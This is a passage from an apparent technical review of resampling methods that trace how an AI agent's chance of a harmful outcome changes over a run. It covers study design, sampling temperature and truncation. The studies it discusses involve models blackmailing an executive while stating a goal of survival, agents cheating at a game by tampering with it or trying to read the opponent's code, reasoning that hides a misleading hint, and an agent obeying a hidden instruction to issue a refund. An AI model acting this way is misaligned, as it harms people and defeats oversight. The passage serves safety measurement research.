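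Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared within about one to four rounds. Replays without any such statement had similar outcomes. Removing the content of planning sentences throughout had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were probably justifications for the blackmail rather than causes of it.

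They describe this as a null finding. The experiment measured the effect of the written sentences, so it does not rule out self-preservation as a motive. A goal could influence a model even when the model does not state it, and deleting the statement would then leave the influence in place.

The result for planning sentences has a different weakness. Some of the apparent importance of planning could come from how the researchers selected replays. They kept only those in which the planning content never returned, and these may already have been likely to end differently. A replay that never contains a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the plan is missing.

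The blackmail results also do not show whether individual risk curves had jumps. Macar and colleagues report averages for each type of sentence and measure changes across several categories of response. A shift from veiled threats to explicit blackmail therefore counts as an effect, even though it would not change a risk curve that treats both as harm.

A further experiment tested whether adding one sentence could prevent the blackmail. The sentences expressed doubts, ethical concerns or the need for a pause. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other runs changed the blackmail rate only a little. The effects were much larger when they sampled sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the desired meaning. Some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. A run can therefore contain points where one sentence would change the outcome, even if the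 sentence the model wrote there had little effect.

The gradual rise comes from Macar and colleagues' study of misleading hints. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, each 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The hint suggested a wrong answer, as in "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

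They then took the first sentence of the reasoning, placed it after the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. If the model still tended towards the hinted answer, the hint's influence must have come through the reasoning, since the hint was no longer in the question.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the prefix grew. Macar and colleagues found "no single pivot point", as they put it in their presentation of the work. They argue that the hint biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 percent less often in the hinted runs.

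The ten individual curves that Macar and colleagues plotted also tended to climb without one dominant spike, so averaging alone does not explain this shape. But the researchers had chosen only runs that ended in the hinted answer, and every curve started from a model that had not seen the hint, so some rise was expected. The gradual shape describes how the reasoning transferred the hint's influence to that unhinted model. The original model, which had seen the hint, might have had a high probability of giving the wrong answer from the start.

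The same paper includes a study with the opposite design, which used many recorded runs but only one replay from each sentence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite a job candidate to an interview. They recorded 500 runs for each version of a résumé, without selecting them by outcome, and grouped similar sentences across runs. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, made an invitation less likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. This design can estimate the average effect of a type of sentence, but one replay per cut point is far too few to draw a curve for a single run.

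### Tool calls

Kroiz and colleagues gave agents a command line and had them play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. The agents first played a practice game that they were bound to lose against a perfect opponent. In the official game, a win earned 10 points, and the agents could buy a hint (for 7 points, for example) or cheat by tampering with the game.

Their curves show the fraction of replays with a hint among those with either a hint or cheating. They classified replays that contained both by whichever came first. A falling curve means cheating becomes more common relative to hints. The fraction leaves out replays in which the agent did neither, so it doesn't give the probability that the agent will cheat.

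For OpenAI's o3, the researchers resampled two randomly chosen runs with cheating and two with a hint. In one cheating run, the largest change came at the third action, when the agent tried to read the opponent's program code. The attempt failed because the researchers had compiled the code into an unreadable form. In the other, the largest change came at the seventh action, with the same kind of attempt. In the runs with a hint, the largest changes came when the agent started the practice game instead of looking for the code. In one of these runs, the ratio rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over several actions.

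This agreement between four runs is better evidence than a single jump, and it fits a pattern the researchers had seen across many other runs. The cause is unclear. The agent did not obtain the code, so it could not have learned how to exploit it. Two other explanations remain possible, and a curve cut once per action cannot separate them. The error message may have prompted the agent to look for other ways around the rules, or its reasoning before the attempt may already have favoured cheating. The summary of that reasoning mentions wanting to avoid hints to maximise the score.

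GPT-5 produced no comparable pattern. In the run with a hint, the ratio drifted upwards, and the largest changes came at ordinary actions such as reading the game file and starting the practice game. The two runs with cheating had abrupt changes, but at actions that seemed specific to those runs. In one, GPT-5 avoided paying for hints by importing the program that generates them. It did not repeat this in any of 20 replays from just before the action.

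Kroiz and colleagues take this as a warning that a high score may come from a rare sample. An action with a probability of 14 percent would be missing from 20 replays about 5 percent of the time, so this one was probably less common than that. The jump could still be real rather than a measurement error, because an improbable action can cause a large change in risk. The action explains how that particular run came to involve cheating, but it is little evidence of how GPT-5 usually comes to cheat.

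The other run with cheating is harder to interpret. Before one of its two most influential actions, none of the 20 replays involved either cheating or a hint, so the ratio is undefined. At the next cut point, one replay involved cheating and one involved a hint, which gives a ratio of 0.5, but two replays are too few to reveal much about the agent. A curve showing the share of all 20 replays with cheating would have risen only from 0 to 0.05, which is nearly flat.

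A larger sample gives a better estimate of GPT-5's risk partway through the game. Kroiz and colleagues started 200 replays from a point where the agent had explored the game and lost the practice round, and the agent cheated in 43 of them. In a run that went on to end in cheating, most of the rise in risk, from about 0.2 to 1, would come after that point.

The researchers suspect that whole actions were too coarse a unit for GPT-5 and that cutting at sentences might have revealed more structure. This is plausible if an action contains rises and falls in risk that cancel out, or if the aim is to find the influential thought within an action. But if one sentence had raised the risk sharply and nothing later in the action had lowered it, the curve for actions would have shown the jump too. The researchers may just as well have found no common pattern because GPT-5 cheated for different reasons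 in different runs, and three runs with 20 replays per cut point are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The step that makes a harm likely often comes before the action that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay and then calls the refund tool. Because the decision comes before the harmful call, a risk curve would rise before the call and have little room left to rise when the agent makes it.

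Shah's method starts replays from just before each action and compares their rate of harm with the recorded outcome. For a harmful run, the difference is one minus the risk at that cut point. An early, irrelevant action can therefore seem to have a large effect, because a replay from there also resamples the later decision that matters. Shah instead looks for the last action at which a replay can still measurably avert the harm and calls it the point of commitment.

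This rule always looks for one location, even if the risk rose gradually. The location it finds also depends on the number of replays. If the true risk is 0.95, 20 replays will all end in harm 36 percent of the time, and the agent will seem committed even though it could still avoid harm. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes, where it found the decisive action in a sequence of three actions.

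Zhang, who ran the largest of the experiments with agents, claims that under a third of decision points measurably affect the outcome. Zhang used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent completes household tasks through text commands. At each action in 50 runs by Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang repeated the recorded action at least three times and let the model continue to the end each time. For comparison, Zhang sampled four different actions from the model and ran each to the end at least three times.

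The effect of an action is the difference in average success between the two groups. The change on a risk curve instead compares the recorded action with everything the agent might have done at that point, including the same action. The effect was nonzero for 30.5 percent of Qwen's 1,768 actions and 38.3 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's 792 actions.

These shares do not measure how many actions were decisive. In 1,184 of the Qwen cases, every replay failed. Three failures in a row happen about 5 percent of the time even if the chance of success is 63 percent, so, as Zhang acknowledges, the data rule out only very large effects there. Small samples can also make an action appear to have an effect when it has none. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of success whichever action it took, 15 replays would include at least one success 79 percent of the time. The two groups would then almost always have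 different averages, and the action would count as having an effect.

Every replay failed in two thirds of the Qwen cases. The low share may therefore largely reflect how often this small model could not complete the task, whichever action it chose. A risk curve for failure would be flat near 1 in such stretches. A more capable agent's choices could matter at more points, or it could succeed so reliably that the curve is flat near 0.

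Zhang also had to leave out actions for which the model did not produce four different alternatives, which made up 13 percent of actions for Qwen and 27 percent for Llama. For Qwen, these were mostly actions the model was especially likely to choose. Including them would probably have added few jumps, since an almost certain action can barely change the risk.

Zhang tested whether a language model could find the influential actions by rating them, but its ratings did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence for using replays instead of reading transcripts, because the ratings were judged against replays, which were an uncertain standard themselves. Two independent sets of replays produced only weakly correlated rankings of the actions (rank correlation 0.33).

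### The same run at different units

No published study appears to have cut the same harmful agent runs at tokens, sentences and tool calls. *Forking Fast* varied the spacing of cuts within the same runs, but those runs were answers to quiz questions. The blackmail experiments cut runs at sentences, and the cheating experiments cut them at actions. It is therefore unknown how often a jump in risk at a tool call would still appear as a jump at a single sentence or token within that call.

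*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the closest work on agents, tracks how a model's preference for its next action develops as it reasons. It measures this preference at up to 80 points per decision, across 1,276 decisions from 95 runs of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. These measurements can show when the model settles on an action, but not how likely the run is to end in harm. For example, an agent may decide early to open a file, but the harm depends on what it does with the contents.

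The same data allow a rough estimate of how many replays the missing study would need. On average, the reasoning before one decision contained about 120 sentences and 1,860 tokens. A run with 20 such decisions would have 20 cut points if cut once per decision, 2,400 if cut at every sentence and about 37,000 if cut at every token. With 100 replays from each point, the totals are 2,000, 240,000 and about 3.7 million replays, and each replay has to operate the tools until the task ends. Cutting finely only where the coarse curve jumps would avoid most of these replays, but could miss changes that cancel out between coarse cut points.

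## How sampling temperature reshapes the curve

Changing the temperature of the replays changes the probabilities with which the agent picks its tokens, and therefore its chance of ending in harm from every prefix. This produces a different curve, whereas moving the cut points selects different points from the same curve.

### From token probabilities to risk

We can calculate a token's probability at any temperature from the probabilities at T = 1, without knowing the scores:

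p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the token's probability at T = 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses this form of the rule. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At T = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and the same token is only about 1.4 times as likely.

In the five-choice example, harm occurs if at least three of five choices are risky, and the recorded run went risky, cautious, risky, risky, cautious. Suppose each choice is a single token. At T = 1 the risky token has a probability of 0.4. At T = 0.5 this falls to 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31, and at T = 2 it rises to √0.4 / (√0.4 + √0.6) = 0.45. At T = 0 the agent always picks the cautious token because it is likelier. Repeating the earlier calculation with these probabilities gives four curves for the same recorded run.

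| T | Chance of a risky choice | Risk at the start | After choice 1 | After choice 2 | After choice 3 | After choice 4 | Last jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last jump shrinks as the temperature rises. Before the fourth choice, the agent can avoid harm only if both remaining choices are cautious. The jump equals the probability that both are cautious, which is the square of the probability that one is. The recorded choice is the same in every row, but at higher temperatures the agent was already more likely to end in harm before making it.

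Shen and colleagues set the threshold for a cliff at 50 percent of the total change on a fitted curve. With all points weighted equally, this run's share is 100 percent at T = 0, 58 percent at T = 0.5, 53 percent at T = 1 and 51 percent at T = 2. It therefore counts as a cliff at all four temperatures, but only narrowly at the higher ones. On the unfitted curves, the share falls from 100 percent at T = 0 to just under 50 percent at T = 0.5, where the run no longer counts as a cliff.

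Lowering the temperature reduces the risk in this example because the cautious choice is more likely than the risky one. If the risky choice had a probability of 0.6 instead, the curve at T = 1 would be 0.68, 0.82, 0.65, 0.84, 1. Greedy replays would always make the risky choice, so the curve would be 1 from the start.

With more than two possible runs, the effect is harder to predict because temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that sampling at a low temperature is not the same as favoring likely runs. In an adaptation of their example, an agent deletes a folder with a probability of 44 percent and moves it to one of two drives with a probability of 28 percent each. Deletion is the most likely single outcome. But if the first token decides between "delete" and "move", "move" has a probability of 56 percent, so the chance of deletion drops to 38 percent at T = 0.5 and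 to zero under greedy decoding.

A low temperature can also increase risk. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which a model can either plan a calculation or guess the answer. The model is more likely to start by guessing, even though guessing is less likely to lead to the correct answer, and a low temperature makes it guess even more often. An agent with a slight preference for a dangerous shortcut would similarly take it more often at a low temperature.

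### Greedy replays

Under greedy decoding, all replays from the same prefix choose the same tokens. If the tools also give the same responses, every replay ends the same way, so the risk at each point is either 0 or 1 and the curve can't rise gradually. In the five-choice example, risk builds up over several choices at T = 1 but jumps from 0 to 1 at the fourth choice under greedy decoding.

Greedy curves also exaggerate small preferences. A greedy curve starts at 0 if the risky choice has a probability of 0.49, and at 1 if it has a probability of 0.51. At T = 1, the curves would start at 0.48 and 0.52.

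A greedy risk of 0 therefore does not mean that the agent is safe when it samples. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) make this objection to safety tests that use greedy decoding or only a few samples. They built a program that searches the runs an agent could produce under its actual sampling settings, leaving out those below a chosen likelihood. It found harmful runs that the usual tests had missed.

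In practice, greedy decoding is not always repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a token's score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, this rounding difference can change which one the model writes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that more precise 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation in accuracy.

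For agents, the differences can be large. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool-using agents at T = 0, and only 100 of 180 pairs of repeated runs had identical output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and describes one pair at T = 0 that matched for 93 tokens. At the next token, one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded. In general, T = 0 only delayed such splits. For one agent, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at T = 1 and at token 56 at T = 0.

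A greedy risk curve can therefore contain values such as 0.3, but these depend on near-ties and on the hardware, and don't measure the agent's ordinary uncertainty. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 contributes nothing to them, although at T = 1 almost half of the replays would pick the less likely token.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, give an idea of how irregular greedy curves can be. They had seven models solve competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding, cut the reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and ran one greedy replay from each cut point. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, every replay would have ended with the recorded run's answer. But when a model got the problem wrong, the answers often changed from one cut point to the next.

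Something other than the model's choices must have caused these changes. It may have been rounding, or the text may have changed slightly when Hammoud and colleagues inserted each prefix into a new prompt. They also limited every continuation to 8,192 tokens, so replays from later cut points could get further than the recorded run. A risk curve made this way could have several jumps between 0 and 1 that do not correspond to any decision.

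*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), which is about training reasoning models, points out that lowering the temperature changes the quantity being estimated. In the five-choice example, replays at T = 0.5 would agree more, so fewer would be needed, but their estimate of the starting risk would settle at 0.17 instead of 0.32.

### High temperatures

As T increases, each of the five choices approaches a coin toss, and the curve approaches 0.50, 0.69, 0.50, 0.75, 1. These limits are the same whether the risky choice started with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so at very high temperatures the curve depends almost entirely on how the task is built rather than on the agent.

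A real model has many thousands of tokens to choose from, which makes high temperatures more disruptive. Suppose one suitable token has a probability of 99 percent at T = 1 and a hundred unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1 percent equally. At T = 2, the suitable token has a weight of √0.99 = 0.995, and the others have a weight of √0.0001 = 0.01 each, or 1 in total. The model then writes an unsuitable token about half the time.

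*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) tested the effect of temperature on different kinds of tokens. The researchers first measured the entropy at each position in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The most uncertain positions often held words that connect parts of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because".

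Wang and colleagues used one temperature for the uncertain fifth and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. The formula helps explain this, since lowering the temperature has almost no effect on a token that is already nearly certain, but raising it makes many bad alternatives more likely.

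Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens "forking tokens", but an uncertain token is not necessarily a forking point on a risk curve, because a model may be undecided between two synonyms that lead to the same outcome. They also measured only the accuracy of complete solutions. Researchers could use the same technique in replays to find out whether a higher temperature changes a risk curve through the agent's real choices or by damaging the text between them.

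Damaged text can make harm less likely, because an agent that can no longer write a valid command can't use it to delete files. It can also make harm more likely, because an agent that makes more mistakes may delete the wrong files. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier research in which changing only settings such as temperature made models comply with harmful requests much more often.

Moderate sampling temperatures can also make an agent more capable. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4 percent of its tasks at T = 1 but only 20.4 percent at T = 0, while another did about equally well at 0 and 0.2. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), an agent that plans physical actions succeeded 52.6 percent of the time at T = 0 and 60.0 percent at T = 1.25, but its performance dropped sharply starting at T = 1.75. Part of that improvement may be specific to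 the system, which generated several candidate actions and chose among them. Still, if a harmful act requires skill, its probability could rise and then fall as temperature increases.

Broken replays can also make a jump larger. Before the fourth choice in the five-choice example, the risk at T = 1 is 0.64. If half of the replays broke down before doing anything and counted as harmless, the measured risk would be 0.32. The fourth choice makes harm certain whatever follows, so the risk after it would still be 1, and the jump would grow from 0.36 to 0.68.

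Counting broken replays separately therefore helps. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) do something similar for reasoning models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, where they report how many responses contain a final answer as well as how many are unsafe, because a missing answer is not a refusal.

### Tokens that top-p and top-k remove

Sampling software usually applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, according to *DoubtLess* (2026). Any token that top-k or top-p removes has a probability of exactly zero, and so does every route to harm that begins with it.

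Suppose an agent checks a server 20 times during a task. At each check, it has a 70 percent chance of ignoring a warning, a 26 percent chance of reporting it and a 4 percent chance of turning off the server, which is the harm. A single token determines which of these it does. Without truncation, the risk at the start is 1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56, and it falls slightly after each check that leaves the server on. If the agent turns off the server at the tenth check, the risk just before it is 1 − 0.96¹¹ = 0.36, and the curve jumps by 0.64 to 1.

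Now suppose the replays use top-p with p = 0.95. The probabilities of the two more likely tokens add up to 0.96, which exceeds 0.95, so the software removes the third. No replay can turn off the server, so the curve stays at 0 until the recorded run turns it off, then jumps to 1. The curve no longer shows the risk that accumulated over 20 opportunities. A run recorded with the same top-p setting could not have contained this action, so the jump also depends on the recording and the replays using different settings.

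Raising the temperature can reverse this effect. At T = 2 the three probabilities become 54, 33 and 13 percent. The first two now add up to only 87 percent, so top-p keeps the third. The risk at the start is then 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 0.94, compared with 0 at T = 1. A small increase in temperature can raise the risk a lot if it brings a harmful token back above the cutoff. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, however, so top-k with k = 2 removes the third token at every temperature.

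A zero on a truncated curve can mean either that the agent has no route to harm or that the software has removed it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that switching off both truncation rules leaves the full distribution in place. Comparing replays with and without the rules would distinguish the two cases.

Some resampling methods also truncate, such as by the 5 percent minimum probability that Bigelow and colleagues set for alternative tokens. The minimum applies only to the first token after the cut, so replays can still reach an unlikely token later. But if a rare token matters only at the cut point, the estimate there leaves it out. In the server example, the estimated risk before the last check would be 0 instead of 0.04.

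### Measured effects on whole runs

Most experiments on temperature and safety compare complete responses or runs. The resulting rates show how temperature changes the starting risk, but not whether the risk then rises suddenly or gradually.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested Gemma 3N, a small Google model, on a set of safety prompts in chat, without tools. The model received each prompt 100 times at each temperature. The failure rate rose from about 5.5 percent at T = 0 to 6.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 7.6 percent at T = 1. Failures included harmful answers and other responses where the model should have refused.

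The average changes little, but the risk for individual prompts could change more. In a second experiment, Broadwater tested four models at T = 0 with three samples per prompt. In 81.7 percent of cases the model never failed, while several prompts produced a failure every time. An average failure rate of a few percent can therefore come from many prompts with a risk near 0 and a few with a risk near 1. The curves for these prompts would differ greatly from a curve that starts at the average.

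In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipping if its five answers at a given temperature did not all have the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8 percent of prompts flipped at T = 0, 13.9 percent at T = 0.3, 16.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 19.4 percent at T = 1.

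A flip can occur without a large change in risk. If a model gives a different kind of answer 5 percent of the time, five samples include at least one such answer 23 percent of the time. Inconsistent labelling also caused some of the flips at T = 0. For one model, Larsen attributes at least 9 of 81 flips to it alone.

More flips do not necessarily mean more harm. The rate of full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 percent, though Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may have become less coherent rather than safer. The main implication for risk curves is that a higher temperature makes the outcome of some requests less certain at the start, which leaves the curve more room to move later.

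*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2025) tested eight models as agents on 375 harmful tasks in an environment with 53 simulated tools, once with greedy decoding and once at T = 0.6. When the agents chose their own tools, seven of the eight refused slightly less often at T = 0.6, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 39.5 percent of tasks with greedy decoding and 43.7 percent at T = 0.6. When the researchers told it which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose more, from 78.1 percent with greedy decoding to 87.5 percent at T = 0.6.

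Ma and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety is largely deterministic and not sensitive to random sampling. The similar averages are only weak evidence for this, because an agent could refuse the same number of tasks at both temperatures but different ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found such a pattern in mathematics, where a model could solve some hard problems only at particular temperatures, even with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of safety in Ma and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that failed to plan a complicated task could appear to have refused it.

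### Measured effects along a run

No published study appears to have measured the risk curve of a single agent run at several temperatures. The closest comparison is in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small models on grade-school math word problems at T = 0.2 and T = 1. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* cut the models' reasoning every 16 tokens and ran 16 replays from each cut point to see how the distribution of final answers changed.

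At T = 1 the replays produced a wider range of answers, and their distribution changed more between neighbouring cut points. The models also committed to an answer later. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define commitment as the point from which one answer always accounts for at least 80 percent of the replays. Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others.

The five-choice agent's risk curves move more on average at a higher temperature if we generate new runs at each temperature and use the same settings for the replays, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did. This is because the agent's outcome is less certain at the start. The expected sum of squared changes is r₀(1 − r₀), where r₀ is the starting risk. For this agent, the sum is 0 at T = 0, 0.14 at T = 0.5, 0.22 at T = 1 and 0.24 at T = 2. The last jump became smaller in the earlier table, but that table followed one fixed run instead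 of new runs at each temperature.

Part of the measured increase is probably noise. If two answers each have a true probability of 50 percent and nothing changes between two cut points, estimates from 16 replays at each point still differ by 0.14 on average. When one answer has a true probability of 95 percent, the average difference is only about 0.06. A wider range of answers at T = 1 would therefore produce more apparent movement even on a flat curve. It could also delay the measured commitment, since an answer with a true probability of 90 percent falls below the 80 percent threshold in about one in 15 estimates.

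Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also define a measure that distinguishes jumps from gradual change. They add the absolute values of the changes, square the total, and divide it by the number of changes times the sum of their squares. The measure is 1 if all changes are equal in size and 1/K if only one of K changes is not zero. For the five-choice run, counting all five changes, it is 0.20 at T = 0, 0.65 at T = 0.5, 0.74 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 2. Most of the increase occurs between T = 0 (greedy decoding) and T = 0.5. In their discussion of temperature, they do not report how this measure changed in real models.

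Similar accuracy at two temperatures does not show that the curve has the same shape at both. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used greedy decoding to study when models commit to an answer, then checked whether the findings held at T = 0.6. For one model, accuracy changed from 95.0 to 97.2 percent, and 93 percent of problems had the same answer in all three samples. The paper concludes that the pattern did not depend on greedy decoding. But the check compared final answers and reasoning length, and a model can reach the same answer at both temperatures while committing to it at different points. Detecting such a difference would require repeating the measurements of commitment throughout the run at T = 0.6.

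## When the recorded run and the replays come from different distributions

The risk curves of many runs average out to a flat line if the recorded runs are an unselected sample and the agent produced them with the same settings as the replays. If either condition fails, the average usually slopes. Its first value is the harm rate of replays started from the beginning, and its last value is the share of recorded runs that ended in harm. Therefore

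average change over the whole run = harm rate of the recorded runs − harm rate of the replays

Moving the cut points or adding replays does not remove this difference. The table shows its effect on the five-choice agent, whose run ends in harm if at least three choices are risky.

| Recorded runs | Replays | Average risk at the start | After choice 1 | After choice 2 | After choice 3 | After choice 4 | After choice 5 |
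|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all runs at T = 1 | T = 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| all runs at T = 1 | T = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| greedy run | T = 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harmful runs at T = 1 | T = 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1 |
| harmless runs at T = 1 | T = 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 |

### Different temperatures

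Suppose researchers record an agent's runs at T = 1 and replay them at T = 0.5. Each choice is risky 40 percent of the time in the recorded runs and 31 percent of the time in the replays. Whenever the cut point moves past a choice, the chance that the choice is risky rises from 31 to 40 percent, and the average risk rises by about 0.03. By the end of the run, the average has risen from 0.17 to 0.32, the agent's true harm rate at T = 1. The rise comes from the difference in temperature, not from any particular decision or from the agent becoming more dangerous as it went on. If the researchers had swapped the two temperatures, the average would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.17.

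In general, the expected change at a cut point is

Σ [P_recorded(x) − P_replay(x)] × r(prefix with x added)

where x is the next piece of the run and r is the risk under the replay settings. The sum is zero if the two probabilities agree. For the first choice, it is (0.400 − 0.308) × (0.362 − 0.090) = 0.025. In a real run, the average would climb most at choices that both depend strongly on temperature and matter for the outcome. If there were only one such choice, the climb would look like a jump.

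A single curve from these logs gives correct risks for an agent that continues from those prefixes at T = 0.5. But an agent that had worked at T = 0.5 from the beginning might never have reached those prefixes. For example, in a thousand choices, the agent would make about 400 risky ones at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it would average 308 and almost never reach 400.

### Greedy recorded runs

Bigelow and colleagues used greedy recorded runs in both of their studies, with replays at T = 1 in *Forking Fast*. Under greedy decoding, the five-choice agent makes five cautious choices, so the curve starts at 0.32 and ends at 0. If the risky choice had a probability of 0.6 instead, the agent would make five risky choices, and the curve would climb from 0.68 to 1. Averaging over more recordings would not help, because greedy decoding produces nearly the same run every time.

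GPT-3.5's greedy answers sometimes differed from its most common sampled answers. When Bigelow and colleagues sampled 300 complete answers to the question about the actress, the most common was the correct name, which the greedy run missed. In an arithmetic problem, most of the sampled answers were the correct 21, but the greedy run ended with 3,528. The curves for these runs therefore had to shift from the common answer to the greedy one. They show where the shift happened, but not that GPT-3.5 usually changes course on such questions.

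The design works well for exploring alternatives around the model's most likely path. The run is easy to reproduce, and researchers can check at each token which likely alternatives would have changed the outcome. For GPT-3.5, the average chance that ordinary sampling would pick none of these outcome-changing alternatives was 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task. Greedy runs can also help find better answers. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branches off from them in competition mathematics and takes a majority vote. On one set of problems, 83 percent of the branching points were in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

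A greedy run can't show how the agent's ordinary runs unfold. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) cites earlier research finding that the most likely text tends to be generic, repetitive and awkward. A greedy run can also make the risk look steadier than it usually is. The expected change in risk is zero, so when there are two options, the less likely one always changes the risk more, and greedy decoding always takes the smaller change. For example, the agent's first choice lowers the risk by 0.138 if it is cautious and raises it by 0.207 if it is risky. The squared changes in the greedy run add up to 0.036, compared with an average of 0.217 for runs sampled at T = 1. The shares of GPT-3.5 runs with an abrupt change therefore apply to greedy runs, and abrupt changes may have been more common in ordinary runs.

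If the greedy run is harmless, its curve also doesn't show how the agent reaches harm, which may be what researchers most want to see. The five-choice agent, for example, ends in harm in 32 percent of its runs at T = 1.

### Runs chosen for their harmful ending

Researchers who want to explain a harm naturally start with runs in which it occurred. The average risk across these runs rises even if the recording and the replays use the same settings.

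Let r₀ be the risk at the start and r₁(x) the risk after a first choice x. A share P(x) r₁(x) of all runs begin with x and end in harm. Since a share r₀ of all runs end in harm, x is the first choice in P(x) r₁(x) / r₀ of the harmful ones. The average risk after the first choice in harmful runs is therefore

E[r₁ | harm] = Σ P(x) r₁(x)² / r₀ = E[r₁²] / r₀

The expected value of r₁ over all runs is r₀, so E[r₁²] = r₀² + Var(r₁), which gives

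E[r₁ | harm] = r₀ + Var(r₁) / r₀

For the five-choice agent, r₁ is 0.525 with probability 0.4 and 0.179 with probability 0.6, so its variance is 0.0287. The average risk across harmful runs rises from 0.317 to 0.317 + 0.0287/0.317 = 0.408 after one choice. The agent makes its first choice the same way in every run, but 66 percent of harmful runs begin with a risky choice, compared with 40 percent of all runs.

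The formula also holds later in the run, with the risk at that point in place of r₁. The variance of that risk can't decrease as more of the run becomes known, so the average risk over harmful runs never falls. At the end of the run, the variance is r₀(1 − r₀) and the average is 1.

A rising average over harmful runs is not evidence that risk accumulates, because the average depends only on the variance at each point. A few runs with large jumps can produce the same variance as many runs with small changes.

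A single curve from a harmful run doesn't have this problem. In the original example, the risk after the third choice is 0.64 regardless of why someone picked that run, because the risk depends only on the prefix and the replay settings. The researcher can use the curve to see where the risk rose and by how much, but the rise itself is expected because a harmful run has to end at 1.

The blackmail runs that Macar and colleagues studied were recorded and replayed at the same temperature and top-p, so their distribution differs from that of the replays only because they were selected for ending in blackmail. A type of sentence that raised the risk on average in these runs would not necessarily do so across all runs. For example, the five-choice agent's first choice raises the risk by an average of 0.09 in harmful runs but by zero across all runs.

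### Harmless runs and unselected samples

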